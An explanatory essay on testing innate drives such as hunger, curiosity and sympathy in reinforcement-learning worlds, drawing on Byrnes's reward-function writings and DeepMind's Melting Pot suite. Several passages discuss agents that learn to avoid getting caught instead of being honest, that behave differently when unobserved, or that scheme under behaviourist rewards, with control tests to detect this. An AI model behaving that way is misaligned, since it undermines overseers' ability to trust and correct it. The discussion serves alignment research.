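# Reinforcement-learning worlds as places to test innate drives for AI

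## What is an innate drive, and why test one in a simulated world?

An innate drive is a component of a learning agent's reward function that stays fixed while the agent learns. Evolution supplied these drives in animals, while a programmer writes them for an artificial agent. A newborn mammal, for example, does not have to learn that pain is bad, or that eating is good when it is hungry. Psychologists and neuroscientists also call innate drives "primary rewards", and Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses both terms for brains and machines. Some researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, want to test candidate drives on small simulated agents long before anyone has a powerful one. The aintelope project is one such effort, and Jacob Cannell has proposed closed test worlds that he calls simboxes.

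### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, then receives a new observation and a number, the reward. The reward function is the code that computes this number. For example, a forager on a small grid observes the squares around it and its own energy level, then moves or eats, and the reward function computes a reward from what happens next. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to collect more reward.

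Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to compare a berry now with a bush of berries later. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual quantity to maximise:

r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the next reward, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward delayed by 100 steps keeps about 37 per cent of its weight when γ = 0.99, but almost none when γ = 0.9.

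Most useful actions earn no reward when the agent takes them. Walking towards a bush to eat from it, for example, does not itself feed the agent. The agent therefore learns a value function, which Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, define as the discounted sum of future rewards that an agent can expect from a given state under a given policy. The designer supplies the reward function, but the agent has to learn the value function from experience and may learn one that is wrong or that the designer did not foresee.

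Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives a human example of learned values overriding the reward function. The brain's reward function would score taking a highly addictive drug as good, but many people refuse it in advance because their learned value function scores the whole plan as bad. Some people go further. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram is in effect editing the reward function to agree with the learned values. This is admirable in a person, but a machine that did the same would alarm at least the programmer who expected the reward function they wrote to determine its goals.

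### A learner and its steering

Byrnes is particularly concerned with brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI could do things like invent technologies and run complex projects, and a brain-like one would use algorithms similar to the brain's. He thinks these algorithms are a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns a model of the world and uses it to try out plans before acting.

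In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes argues that more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. Early in life, this part's outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and they become useful only as it learns. This is a weaker claim than the old "blank slate", because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates. Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It is mostly hardwired, runs its own reflexes and sends reward signals to the learning part.

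On this view, human and squirrel cortexes are vaguely similar learning machines that do different things mainly because different rewards train them. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes gives the admittedly oversimplified example of a human brainstem that rewards social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts in the autumn. He distinguishes drives from goals. Wanting to get out of debt is a goal, not a drive, because no hardwired circuit contains the concept of debt. Such goals come from innate drives combined with everything a person has learned.

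The neuroscience is unsettled. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes counts connectionists such as Randall O'Reilly as probable allies. He counts evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides as opponents because they hold that the cortex comes with innate modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory would lead us to expect a lot of specialized innate circuitry in those regions, but the essay also calls the theory far from validated in its details. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI will take this brain-like form. According to Asterisk, many think that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, may suffice without continual learning or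 an explicit world model. Byrnes himself granted in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that those models had not yet plateaued.

### Why the reward function deserves study

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes argues that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has an enormous influence on what the agent ends up doing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games, gets better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and better at losing if the signs are swapped. At a superhuman level, losing on purpose amounts to mastery of a different game. In his announcement of the revised series, Byrnes writes that AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, would emit random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

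Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He finds the same imbalance among neuroscientists who work close to AI, who study how reward signals train the cortex but largely ignore the circuits that compute those signals. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) make a similar complaint from within neuroscience in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, saying that traditional models define reward more or less arbitrarily. This criticism is fairer to textbooks than to the research literature, which has plenty on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards so that an agent learns a chosen task faster. The neglected question is which motives to give the agent in the first place.

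Writing the reward function is also the hard part. Suppose a programmer wants an honest agent and writes a penalty for lying. The penalty can only apply when something detects the lie, so the agent learns from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes thinks a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die. Human compassion gives him some hope, since it suggests that at least one reward function sometimes leads to kindness. According to his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, nobody has yet worked out what code would do the same for a machine.

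In the December post, Byrnes pointed out that a person learns to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while engineers have needed 15 years and five billion dollars to teach a machine. A reader replied that much of this gap came from the person's years of earlier experience and from roads that people have redesigned over decades for human drivers. The reward function did not seem to the reader to be the main cause. What a drive leads to likewise depends on the learner and the world it learns in, so nobody can predict the result from the reward function alone.

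The best argument for simulation is that a researcher can train the same agent in the same world with a drive switched on, switched off and at half strength, repeat each run twenty times, and compare what the agents do. If "sympathy" produces harmful behavior, the harm stays inside the simulation. Experiments with small agents will not settle how a drive would affect an AGI, because a capable planner will think of plans far outside its training, where its learned values can differ from the reward function. Still, a drive that causes bad behavior in a simple grid world probably shouldn't be tried in anything bigger.

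### Hunger in two lines of code

Bodily need is the easiest motive to write down. Keramati and Gutkin proposed the now standard version in 2011, building on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce their needs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, use it in this form:

r(t+1) = β(D(t) − D(t+1))

D(t) measures how far an internal variable, such as energy, lies from its set point at step t. The constant β is positive and scales the result. If the agent moves closer to the set point, D falls and the reward is positive; if it moves away, the reward is negative. With β = 1, a set point of 9 and D as the plain absolute difference, the whole drive is this:

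```
def hunger_reward(before, after, set_point=9, beta=1):
    return beta * (abs(set_point - before) - abs(set_point - after))
```

If an agent's target energy is 9, a meal that takes it from 4 to 6 cuts its distance from the target from 5 to 3 and earns +2. The same meal at energy 9 takes it to 11, which increases the distance from 0 to 2, so the agent loses 2. The reward for eating therefore depends on the agent's need, whereas a flat reward of +2 for every meal would reward the agent for eating forever.

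An agent also cannot profit by starving itself for the sake of the relief. Dropping from 9 to 4 costs 5 and climbing back earns 5, which comes to nothing, and with discounting it comes to a loss because the cost falls first. A little algebra shows that this holds in general. Add up the discounted rewards for β = 1 over an endless run and most terms combine, leaving

D(0) − (1 − γ)·[D(1) + γ·D(2) + γ²·D(3) + …]

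The agent cannot change D(0), its starting distance from the set point, so it can earn more reward only by keeping later distances small. Yoshida and colleagues state that maximising reward is equivalent to minimising deviation from the set point, and they note that the proof requires discounting.

The reward also depends on the shape of D. If D is the absolute difference, two units of food are worth 2 to any agent that is at least two units short. If D is the squared difference, as in Yoshida and Man's grid world, a meal that raises energy from 4 to 6 earns 25 − 9 = 16, while one that raises it from 7 to 9 earns only 4. The hungrier agent gets more reward from the same food, as a hungry animal does.

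In the early theory, the agent's internal state changed only when the agent acted, so the agent could eat until it reached the set point and then stop for good. Laurencon and colleagues let the internal state drift by itself. If energy in the example falls by 1 at every step, an agent that stands still at 9 drops to 8 and then to 7, so it has to keep finding food.

### Bodily, curiosity and social drives

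Thirst, temperature and fatigue can each use the same formula as hunger, with one internal variable and one set point. For these drives, the world only has to provide a body that runs down and a way to restore it.

A curiosity drive rewards novelty, surprise, or gains in the agent's ability to predict. The reward depends on what the agent has already learned, so exploring a cave brings a large reward on the first visit and a small one on the fiftieth. In *Two subsystems* Byrnes treats curiosity as something an AGI will probably need early in training, when it knows too little to see that finding things out is useful. Later the agent may seek information because doing so has worked before, and the designer could switch the drive off. He doubts that curiosity alone can direct a learner toward anything in particular. The learner might find deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and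 ignore people, and newborn humans seem to have an extra mechanism that forces their attention onto faces. Yoshida and colleagues see curiosity and bodily need as complementary, since curiosity can help an agent explore while it tries to satisfy a bodily need.

Social drives tie reward to another agent's condition, or to its opinion. Yoshida and Man build a simple one by adding the partner's need, with a weight w, to the agent's own:

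D = D(self) + w·D(partner)

They set w = 0.5. In the earlier example, the agent has energy 9, its partner has energy 4, and two units of food are available. If the agent eats the food, its reward is -2. If it gives the food to its partner, the partner's distance falls from 5 to 3, and the agent gets half of that change, a reward of 1. When both have energy 4, eating gives the agent a reward of 2 and giving the food away gives it 1, so on immediate reward alone the agent feeds itself first.

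This is a very thin sort of sympathy. In the simplest version, the simulator gives the agent its partner's energy level as a number. Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which the agent learns how its own internal state shows in its expressions, then uses that to estimate its partner's state from the partner's expressions. Agents learned to help in that version too. Human social feeling is harder to specify. Asterisk's essay describes a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, although her brainstem has no representation of "colleague" or "scientist". Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect such concepts to the innate reactions. On this account, the reward depends on what she is thinking, so it is not "behaviourist", his word for a reward that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world.

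Byrnes expects developers to include something like curiosity without being urged to, because their systems will not work otherwise, but he does not expect the same of social drives. In his view, high-functioning sociopaths show that a mind can understand the world well without the usual social instincts, so a developer who wants only capability has no need to add them. For alignment, social drives are therefore the most important to test.

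### The reward that comes with the world

Ready-made worlds usually come with a task reward, such as a point for each achievement. If eating also earns points, an experimenter who adds hunger but keeps the task reward will not know whether the agent eats because of the hunger or the points.

The clean solution is to delete the task reward, so that the drive is the agent's only source of reward. The trouble is that some drives fire rarely. An agent with nothing but the social drive above, whose partner starves unless the agent stumbles on the act of giving, may go a long time without learning anything. The alternative is to keep both and weight them:

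r = r(task) + λ·r(drive)

Suppose an achievement earns a reward of 1, and a meal that raises energy from 4 to 6 earns a reward of 2 multiplied by λ. At λ = 1, the meal earns more than the achievement. At λ = 0.1, it earns only 0.2, and the agent may well neglect eating to pursue achievements. A single value of λ therefore proves little, and the experimenter has to try several, including zero as a control. Even with the achievement rewards removed, other incentives can remain. If death ends the episode, an agent that expects future reward has a reason to eat whether or not it was given a hunger drive.

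Most experimenters will want to use an existing world. The obvious candidates, which were developed for other research, are Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games; Crafter and NetHack, in which a single character tries to survive; the three-dimensional worlds of Minecraft and XLand; and simulators of infants and animals. The right choice depends on the drive. Testing hunger requires a body whose energy runs down, testing curiosity requires something left to discover, and testing sympathy requires another agent whose condition can improve or worsen.

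## What must a world provide before a drive can be tested in it?

Tests of hunger, curiosity and sympathy require different things from a world. Across the three drives, there are six requirements: code that accepts a custom reward, social partners with needs of their own, long horizons, a state rich enough to separate a drive's trigger from its intended object, ways to observe and intervene, and enough speed for many repeated runs. A serious test of sympathy needs all six, but hunger can be tested without social partners.

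### A custom reward and a partner with needs

The hunger function in the previous section takes the agent's energy before and after each step. The experimenter's code has to obtain both numbers at every step and pass the function's output to the learning algorithm in place of the task reward. A wrapper, which is a short program between the world and the agent, can usually do this. But if a game shows energy only as a row of hearts on the screen, the experimenter has to read the hearts from the picture or change the game's source code. The experimenter also needs to be able to stop death from ending the episode, because that ending would give the agent a second reason to eat.

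A curiosity reward depends on how well the agent's network predicted what the agent saw. The reward code therefore has to run inside the training program, where it can read both the network and the world, rather than only in a wrapper around the world.

A test of sympathy needs a partner that behaves differently when it is hungry, unlike a villager who walks the same route all day whether fed or starving. The agent also needs ways to help or harm the partner, such as giving it food or stealing its food. A second learning agent is a natural partner, but it changes during training, so sharing may increase only because the partner has learned to beg. A scripted partner is easier to interpret, but the agent may just memorise the script, so a careful experimenter would use both kinds.

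### How far ahead the agent looks

Suppose an agent steals from its partner and, 1,000 steps later, the partner refuses to share its winter store. Whether the refusal affects the agent's choice to steal depends on the discount factor γ, because a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. This weight falls to about 37 per cent after roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, a delay called the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
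|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent learns almost as if the refusal never happened. Discounting affects bodily drives in the same way. For example, an agent with one berry can eat it now, or plant it and harvest a bush 1,000 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the bush has to yield about 23,000 berries before planting is the better choice, compared with three at γ = 0.999.

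The experimenter has to check both the episode length and the discount factor γ, because either can limit how far ahead an agent looks. An agent with γ = 0.99 can live for 10,000 steps and still choose as though hardly anything beyond the next few hundred mattered. Raising γ to 0.999 achieves little if every episode ends after 200 steps.

Setting γ very close to 1 makes learning slower and noisier, because the agent must estimate a sum of thousands of uncertain future rewards. One alternative is to let the agent decide less often. If it picks an action once every four simulator steps, a consequence 1,000 steps away is only 250 decisions away, and with γ = 0.99 per decision it keeps about 8 per cent of its weight. For a related reason, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an agent with two levels. The upper level chooses a target and holds it for several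 steps, while the lower level works out the movements.

Some tests of sympathy don't need a long horizon. If the reward includes the partner's energy, feeding a starving partner increases the reward on the next step, while leaving the partner's winter store alone increases it much later.

### A drive's trigger and its object

Every drive has a trigger, which is what its code detects, and an intended object, which is what the designer hoped the agent would care about. In a very simple world, the trigger is present exactly when the intended object is. If the partner is the only red square on a grid, an agent that feeds its partner and an agent that feeds red squares behave identically, and no amount of data from that grid can distinguish them.

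A curiosity drive that rewards prediction error should lead the agent to things it can learn about. A well-known problem is that a television showing random noise also triggers the drive, because the noise stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Rewarding improvement in prediction helps, since the agent can't get better at predicting noise. Rewarding information about the state of the world is less safe because, as Belikov points out, every throw of a fair die supplies ln 6 (about 1.8) nats of information, however many times the agent has thrown it before.

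A related drive, empowerment, rewards an agent for being able to reliably produce many different outcomes. An agent with this drive may spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and thinks that changing the agent alone probably won't fix it. A world for testing curiosity should therefore contain a source of noise and an absorbing toy, as well as something worth learning.

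Evolution's triggers are crude too. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes a spider detector in the brainstem that responds to simple patterns of shape and motion. It fires at centipedes and harmless spiders but misses an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he gives examples of the same two kinds of error in sympathy: strong concern for the suffering of teddy bears and indifference to the suffering of slaves. A person may feel no sympathy because they are not paying attention, see the sufferer as a thing or an enemy, or wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine.

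A small world can include counterparts to several of these errors: a doll with a partner's face, a partner with an unfamiliar body, and a partner that looks well while it starves. It should also have a wall that the agent can stand behind to avoid seeing its partner. Sympathy makes another person's pain unpleasant, and Byrnes notes that looking away relieves the unpleasantness just as helping does. If the partner is always in view, an experimenter can't find out whether the agent would help or look away.

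### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes counts almost every reward function in the research literature as behaviourist, meaning that the reward does not depend on what the agent is thinking. Examples include the score in a video game and the usual feedback signal for chatbots, where a second model rates the chatbot's text. Hunger is also behaviourist, since energy is a fact about the simulated body, but curiosity is not, because two agents that see the same thing get different rewards if they predicted it differently.

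Byrnes thinks human sympathy is not behaviourist either, and he uses spiders to explain how such a reward could work. The genome can build a rough detector for a big spider in an animal's field of view, and that detector can trigger a negative reward. If the spider is near but out of sight, the danger is similar, but no innate detector can pick it up, because the only evidence is what the animal knows.

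At first the animal may avoid the unseen spider too, since the two situations have so much in common. But if the unseen spider never brings a negative reward, the animal will eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine, so when it sees a spider it will shut its eyes to feel better.

Byrnes's solution is a learned predictor that feeds into the reward function. The predictor learns which of the animal's concepts were active when the innate detector fired. Later it can trigger the negative reward by itself, so merely believing that a spider is near is unpleasant and gives the animal a lasting reason to stay away.

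For social drives, Byrnes proposes a similar signal that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of one's own species. Faces and voices trigger it directly, and a predictor lets the thought of an absent friend trigger it too. But each time the friend is absent, no face or voice confirms the prediction, so the predictor could learn to stop triggering the signal. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that the predictor keeps running but stops updating when nobody is there.

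He illustrates the result with an omnipotent being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for vaporising a planet of happy aliens, which nobody would ever know about. He refuses, he says, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An agent with a behaviourist reward would have no comparable reason to refuse.

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but much less sure of the particular social circuits he builds from them. An experimenter can still try the design on a simulated agent without first settling how the brain does it.

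To test this drive, the reward code must be able to read the agent's internal activity during training, so that it can respond when the agent represents a hungry partner with no partner in view. The world must also keep simulating the partner when it is out of sight, so that its energy continues to fall. If the game engine froze everything off-screen to save computation, the agent could stop the partner from getting hungrier by looking away.

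A drive for approval would also need partners that form opinions of the agent. Byrnes describes this drive as wanting to be liked by one's friends and idols. A simulated partner could keep a trust score for the agent and lower that score when the partner finds its own food store empty, even if the agent is far away at the time.

### Reading a partner's hunger or recognising it

The easiest sympathy drive to program reads the partner's energy directly from the simulator. This is privileged state, meaning the agent could not sense it for itself. A drive built on it makes no mistakes about the partner, such as confusing it with a doll. The agent also gains nothing by shutting its eyes, because the simulator still supplies the value.

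Outside a simulator, a machine has no direct measure of a person's suffering, so it would have to recognise suffering from faces, voices and context. Every recognition error would become an error in the reward. Trained classifiers often give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and Byrnes expects a reinforcement learner to find and exploit them. For example, an agent rewarded for its partner's smiles might learn to put a smiling mask on the partner.

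Recognition also faces what Byrnes and others call the symbol grounding problem. A network that learns from scratch may well form a pattern of activity that stands for "my partner is hungry", but the reward code has to find that pattern without a label. In Byrnes's account of the brain, innate detectors supply the first labels. An experimenter could imitate this by giving the agent a simple detector for cries and letting a predictor learn the other signs of hunger.

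Only a drive that must recognise its partner through the agent's own senses faces these problems, so it is the more informative test for a real-world design. Privileged state is still a sensible place to start. If an agent with perfect knowledge of its partner's hunger treats the partner badly, better recognition probably won't fix the drive. The experimenter also needs the true hunger level to judge what the agent did. The experimenter could instead train the recogniser on true values and then take them away, but that requires correct labels, and a designer working with real people would have only some of them.

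### Observing, intervening and repeating

The world must at least log everyone's true energy, position and actions. It is much more useful if the experimenter can also change these values and save a moment to replay later. Suppose the agent is carrying food and its partner is hungry. The experimenter can rerun this moment with the partner fed, hidden or replaced by a doll, keeping everything else the same. If the agent walks over in one version and not in another, the change to the partner explains the difference. Without saved states, the experimenter has to wait for similar moments to occur by chance, and these will differ in many other ways.

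Speed matters most for drives with small effects, because detecting them takes many runs. Suppose agents with a sympathy drive keep their partner alive in 12 of 20 runs, and agents without it do so in 8 of 20. If the drive had no effect and the partner had a 50% chance of surviving each run, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The same proportions in 200 runs of each kind would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

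But that means training 400 agents. At 10 million steps each, they need 4 billion steps, which take about 11 hours at 100,000 steps per second and 46 days at 1,000. In a game that runs at 20 steps per second, they take more than six years. Running many copies in parallel shortens the wait, but the machines still cost money.

### Scarce energy and shared channels

Belikov's research agenda of September 2026 has specific advice on what such worlds should contain. He wants to know whether intrinsic rewards, which depend only on what an agent itself observes, can produce adaptive behaviour without an outside goal. In nature, he argues, two things stop animals from camping on toys: energy is scarce, and other creatures get in the way. He proposes a predator–prey world in which energy changes like this:

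energy next = energy now − cost of the action + food eaten

The agent's energy stays between zero and a fixed maximum. As energy falls, the agent's movements become weaker and more erratic. Catching prey restores energy but brings no direct reward. An agent with an empowerment drive should hunt anyway, because a tired agent has less control over what happens next.

In a world like Belikov's, an agent might keep itself well fed without a hunger drive, so showing that an agent with the drive eats well proves little unless it is compared with an agent that lacks the drive.

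Belikov also warns that an agent may follow prey for reasons unrelated to energy, such as curiosity about prey that dodges. He therefore proposes a version in which low energy has no effect on movement, and another in which the food stays still. His measures include average energy, time spent on toys and the energy level at which the agent sets off after prey. The last seems the most useful for testing hunger, because if the agent sets off as readily at 90 per cent of its maximum energy as at 20 per cent, hunger is probably not the reason.

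For groups of agents, Belikov recommends trying shared communication channels. Agents could send messages to their neighbours, or they could all receive a single broadcast that averages the group's messages. He loosely models the broadcast on hormones and on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release signalling molecules that coordinate the group. He would compare groups that have no communication, only local messages, only the broadcast, or both channels.

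However, agents can communicate a lot without cooperating. If one agent picks at random from eight messages and its partner has a different fixed reply to each, the sender fully controls what it hears back. This gives it three bits of empowerment per exchange, even if the messages mean nothing. Belikov suggests that agents might refuse to answer when energy is limited. Adding other agents may not prevent camping either, since they may behave predictably or divide the toys among themselves. All of this is still a plan for experiments, with no results yet.

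### Control tests for sympathy

In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Batson (2009) asks whether people ever care about another person's welfare as an ultimate goal. La Rochefoucauld thought even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain, but Batson hypothesizes that empathic concern produces such a goal. A reinforcement learner's algorithm always works to increase the learner's own reward, so the experimenter can instead ask whether the agent helps because its partner is in need or because helping brings something else, such as food in return.

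The basic control is a run with the sympathy drive switched off and the agent's own hunger left in place. If the agent helps just as much, the drive is not the cause. This run would also bear on a dispute about human empathy. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural consequence of learned reward models and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar situations, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu. If he is right, an agent without a sympathy drive might help a little early in training and then stop, once it has learned that its partner's hunger does it no harm. The experimenter should therefore measure helping throughout training.

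Another test replaces the partner with an object that has the same surface cues, such as a doll with a hungry face. Feeding the doll once is a reasonable mistake, because the agent may have no way to tell it from a real partner. But the doll never eats, and its face never changes. If the agent keeps feeding it while a real partner starves nearby, the drive is responding to the face rather than to hunger.

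To find out whether the agent only avoids getting caught, the experimenter can let it watch its partner bury food, then compare what it does when left alone with the food and when the partner is watching. An agent that steals only when alone has probably learned to fear the consequences of being caught. This test works best with a drive that relies on the agent's own senses, because a drive that reads privileged state would register the partner's loss whether or not anyone saw the theft.

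The test is also more useful if the agent keeps learning over many such chances. If its restraint fades as it learns that unseen thefts go unpunished, its drive has the same weakness as the drive of the animal that shuts its eyes to the spider.

Punishing the agent for failing this test would be a poor way to train it. Byrnes compares such training to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave, and he will if a riot leaves the front door open. Byrnes recommends setting traps of this kind to check an AI's behaviour, but not as the main way of giving it good motives.

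Finally, the experimenter should test the agent with unfamiliar partners, because agents that train together can settle into habits that work only with each other. The new partners should have different bodies, signs of distress and needs, such as warmth instead of food. Changing one of these at a time will show which differences stop the agent from helping.

### Weak learners and selfish helpers

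An agent may let its partner starve because it has not noticed the hunger or has not discovered that it can hand over food, so the starvation alone doesn't show that the drive failed. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes makes the same point about people. If Alice does not know that Bob is suffering, or is abroad and cannot help, her inaction is almost no evidence about her sympathy.

A useful check is to train a separate agent with a plain reward for delivering food to the partner. If that agent can't learn to do it either, the problem is in the learner or the world. The experimenter should also count how often the sympathy reward occurred during training, because an agent that received it only twice in a million steps had little to learn from.

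The opposite mistake is to credit the drive for help that the agent would give anyway because it benefits from helping. A partner may later share food or keep predators away, and if the partner's death ends the episode, the agent has a strong reason to keep it alive. The experimenter can remove these incentives one at a time, for instance by making the partner unable to return the help, then letting the episode continue after the partner dies.

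It also helps to vary how much energy the agent loses by helping. The simple drive from the previous section gives the partner's need half the weight of the agent's own. If both are short of energy, giving the partner two units therefore earns the agent a reward of 1. In a single choice where neither can find more food and the partner cannot repay, the agent should give if it would lose less than one unit of its own energy, and refuse if it would lose more. If it still gives when it would lose three units, it is probably acting out of habit, or for some benefit that the experimenter has overlooked.

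## What kind of social partners does Melting Pot offer?

Melting Pot, an open-source suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, includes hundreds of test situations in which a trained agent must interact with unfamiliar agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built the first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), because existing suites were not designed to measure how agents cope with new situations.

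### From game to score

A researcher first picks a substrate, which is a game with its map, objects and rules. They then train a group of agents, called the focal population, on it for as long as they like, with any algorithm and any reward.

In the test, bots from a background population fill some of the player slots. DeepMind trained these bots separately, and the focal agents have never met them and get no further training for the test. A substrate combined with a particular set of bots is called a scenario. When the focal agents outnumber the bots, the scenario tests whether the group's habits persist when a few strangers join. When the bots are the majority, the focal agents have to fit in with them.

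The result is the average reward of the m focal players over an episode:

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The bots' rewards do not count. To compare games, Leibo and colleagues rescale R so that the worst agent they tried scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself. If these two earn 10 and 60, a focal population that earns 35 scores 0.5.

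*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. Most are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The games have two to sixteen players, and episodes commonly last 1,000 or 2,000 steps. In most games, an agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to each side. It receives this view as a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels.

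The rescaled scores can mislead. In the two-player game Coins, a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. An agent that moves at random does so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play, they found none had learned to cooperate. Anyone testing a drive should therefore report raw rewards and also look at how the agents behave.

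### Bots trained with made-up rewards

DeepMind's researchers shaped many of the bots by adjusting their rewards during training. In Commons Harvest, players eat apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes another player, and the researchers produced pacifist bots by subtracting reward whenever a bot fired. For more complicated characters, they trained bots on several simple behaviours and linked these with a little Python code, such as "if this event happens, run that behaviour". One such bot in the game Clean Up cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

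The bots keep these habits in the test even when the original reason for them is gone. In one version of Commons Harvest, some bots never cross the middle of the orchard because they lost reward for crossing it in training, although the test has no such penalty. The bots are convenient partners for an experiment because each one follows the same policy in every run.

### Adding a drive to Clean Up

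In Clean Up, seven players each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river, where pollution builds up at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and past a certain point they stop growing. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard while the others go on eating, and each player earns more if another does the cleaning.

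Suppose a bout of cleaning costs an agent two apples and gives each of the other six players one more. An agent that counts only its own apples should stay in the orchard. The experimenter could add a simple social drive to the reward in the training code:

r = own apples + w · (apples eaten by the other six)

The bout is now worth −2 + 6w, so the agent should clean if w is above one third. Melting Pot's rules allow the training code to read the other players' rewards from the simulator. The test scenarios don't supply those rewards, so during testing the agent has to rely on what it observes.

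A clean river in training could mean several things. The agent might have learned that cleaning helps others to eat, or it might have settled into a fixed shift, or it might clean whatever the river looks like. Version 2.0 has nine held-out scenarios for Clean Up, and some of them can separate these possibilities:

| Players | What the bots do | What the scenario can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 focal agents, 4 altruists | Clean most of the time and rarely eat | Whether the agents go on cleaning when the river does not need them |
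| 4 focal agents, 3 free riders | Eat and never clean | Whether the agents still clean when others take much of the benefit |
| 3 focal agents, 4 turn-takers | Switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | Whether the agents notice when their help is useful |
| 6 focal agents, 1 reciprocator | Cleans while at least two others clean | Whether the agents do enough to keep a partner cooperating |

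The first version of Melting Pot also had a test that filled every player slot with copies of one agent. In Clean Up, free riders do badly because nobody cleans, and agents that are too altruistic also do badly.

In the free-rider scenario, an agent that keeps feeding the free riders may lose points on the official score because its social drive works as the designer intended. An experimenter testing for sympathy should therefore also record what the bots earn. Leibo and colleagues did this as a secondary measure, and they also calculated how equally rewards were spread among the bots.

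The experimenter may also need to change the discount factor. Each shift for the turn-taking bots lasts 200 steps. DeepMind's baseline agents used γ = 0.99, so they gave a reward 200 steps away only 13 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

### What happened when agents shared every reward

The simplest social drive gives every agent the group's average reward. Leibo and colleagues tested it on their original 21 substrates with three learning algorithms. Each algorithm had a selfish version, trained on each agent's own reward, and a "prosocial" version, trained on the group average. They left out the prosocial version in zero-sum games, where the average is always zero. Every agent trained for a billion steps and was then tested with the held-out bots.

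Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. The open version of Commons Harvest shows how this can happen. At each step, an eaten apple has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back if at least three others remain nearby, 0.5 per cent if there are two and 0.1 per cent if there is one. These chances mean average waits of 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. If no apples remain nearby, it never grows back. Leibo and colleagues report these average rewards for agents trained with V-MPO, the algorithm that did best overall:

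| Players | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar agents | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 14 familiar agents, 2 bots that fire readily | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| 10 familiar agents, 6 such bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |

Among familiar agents, sharing reward quadrupled the harvest. With two unfamiliar bots, which also overharvest, the advantage fell to about 50 per cent, and with six it disappeared. Prosocial agents also struggled with unfamiliar bots in Stag Hunt, where players do best if they cooperate but risk getting nothing if their partner does not. With two of the algorithms, they matched the selfish agents in training but did little better than random against the bots. They had learned to cooperate only by playing with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

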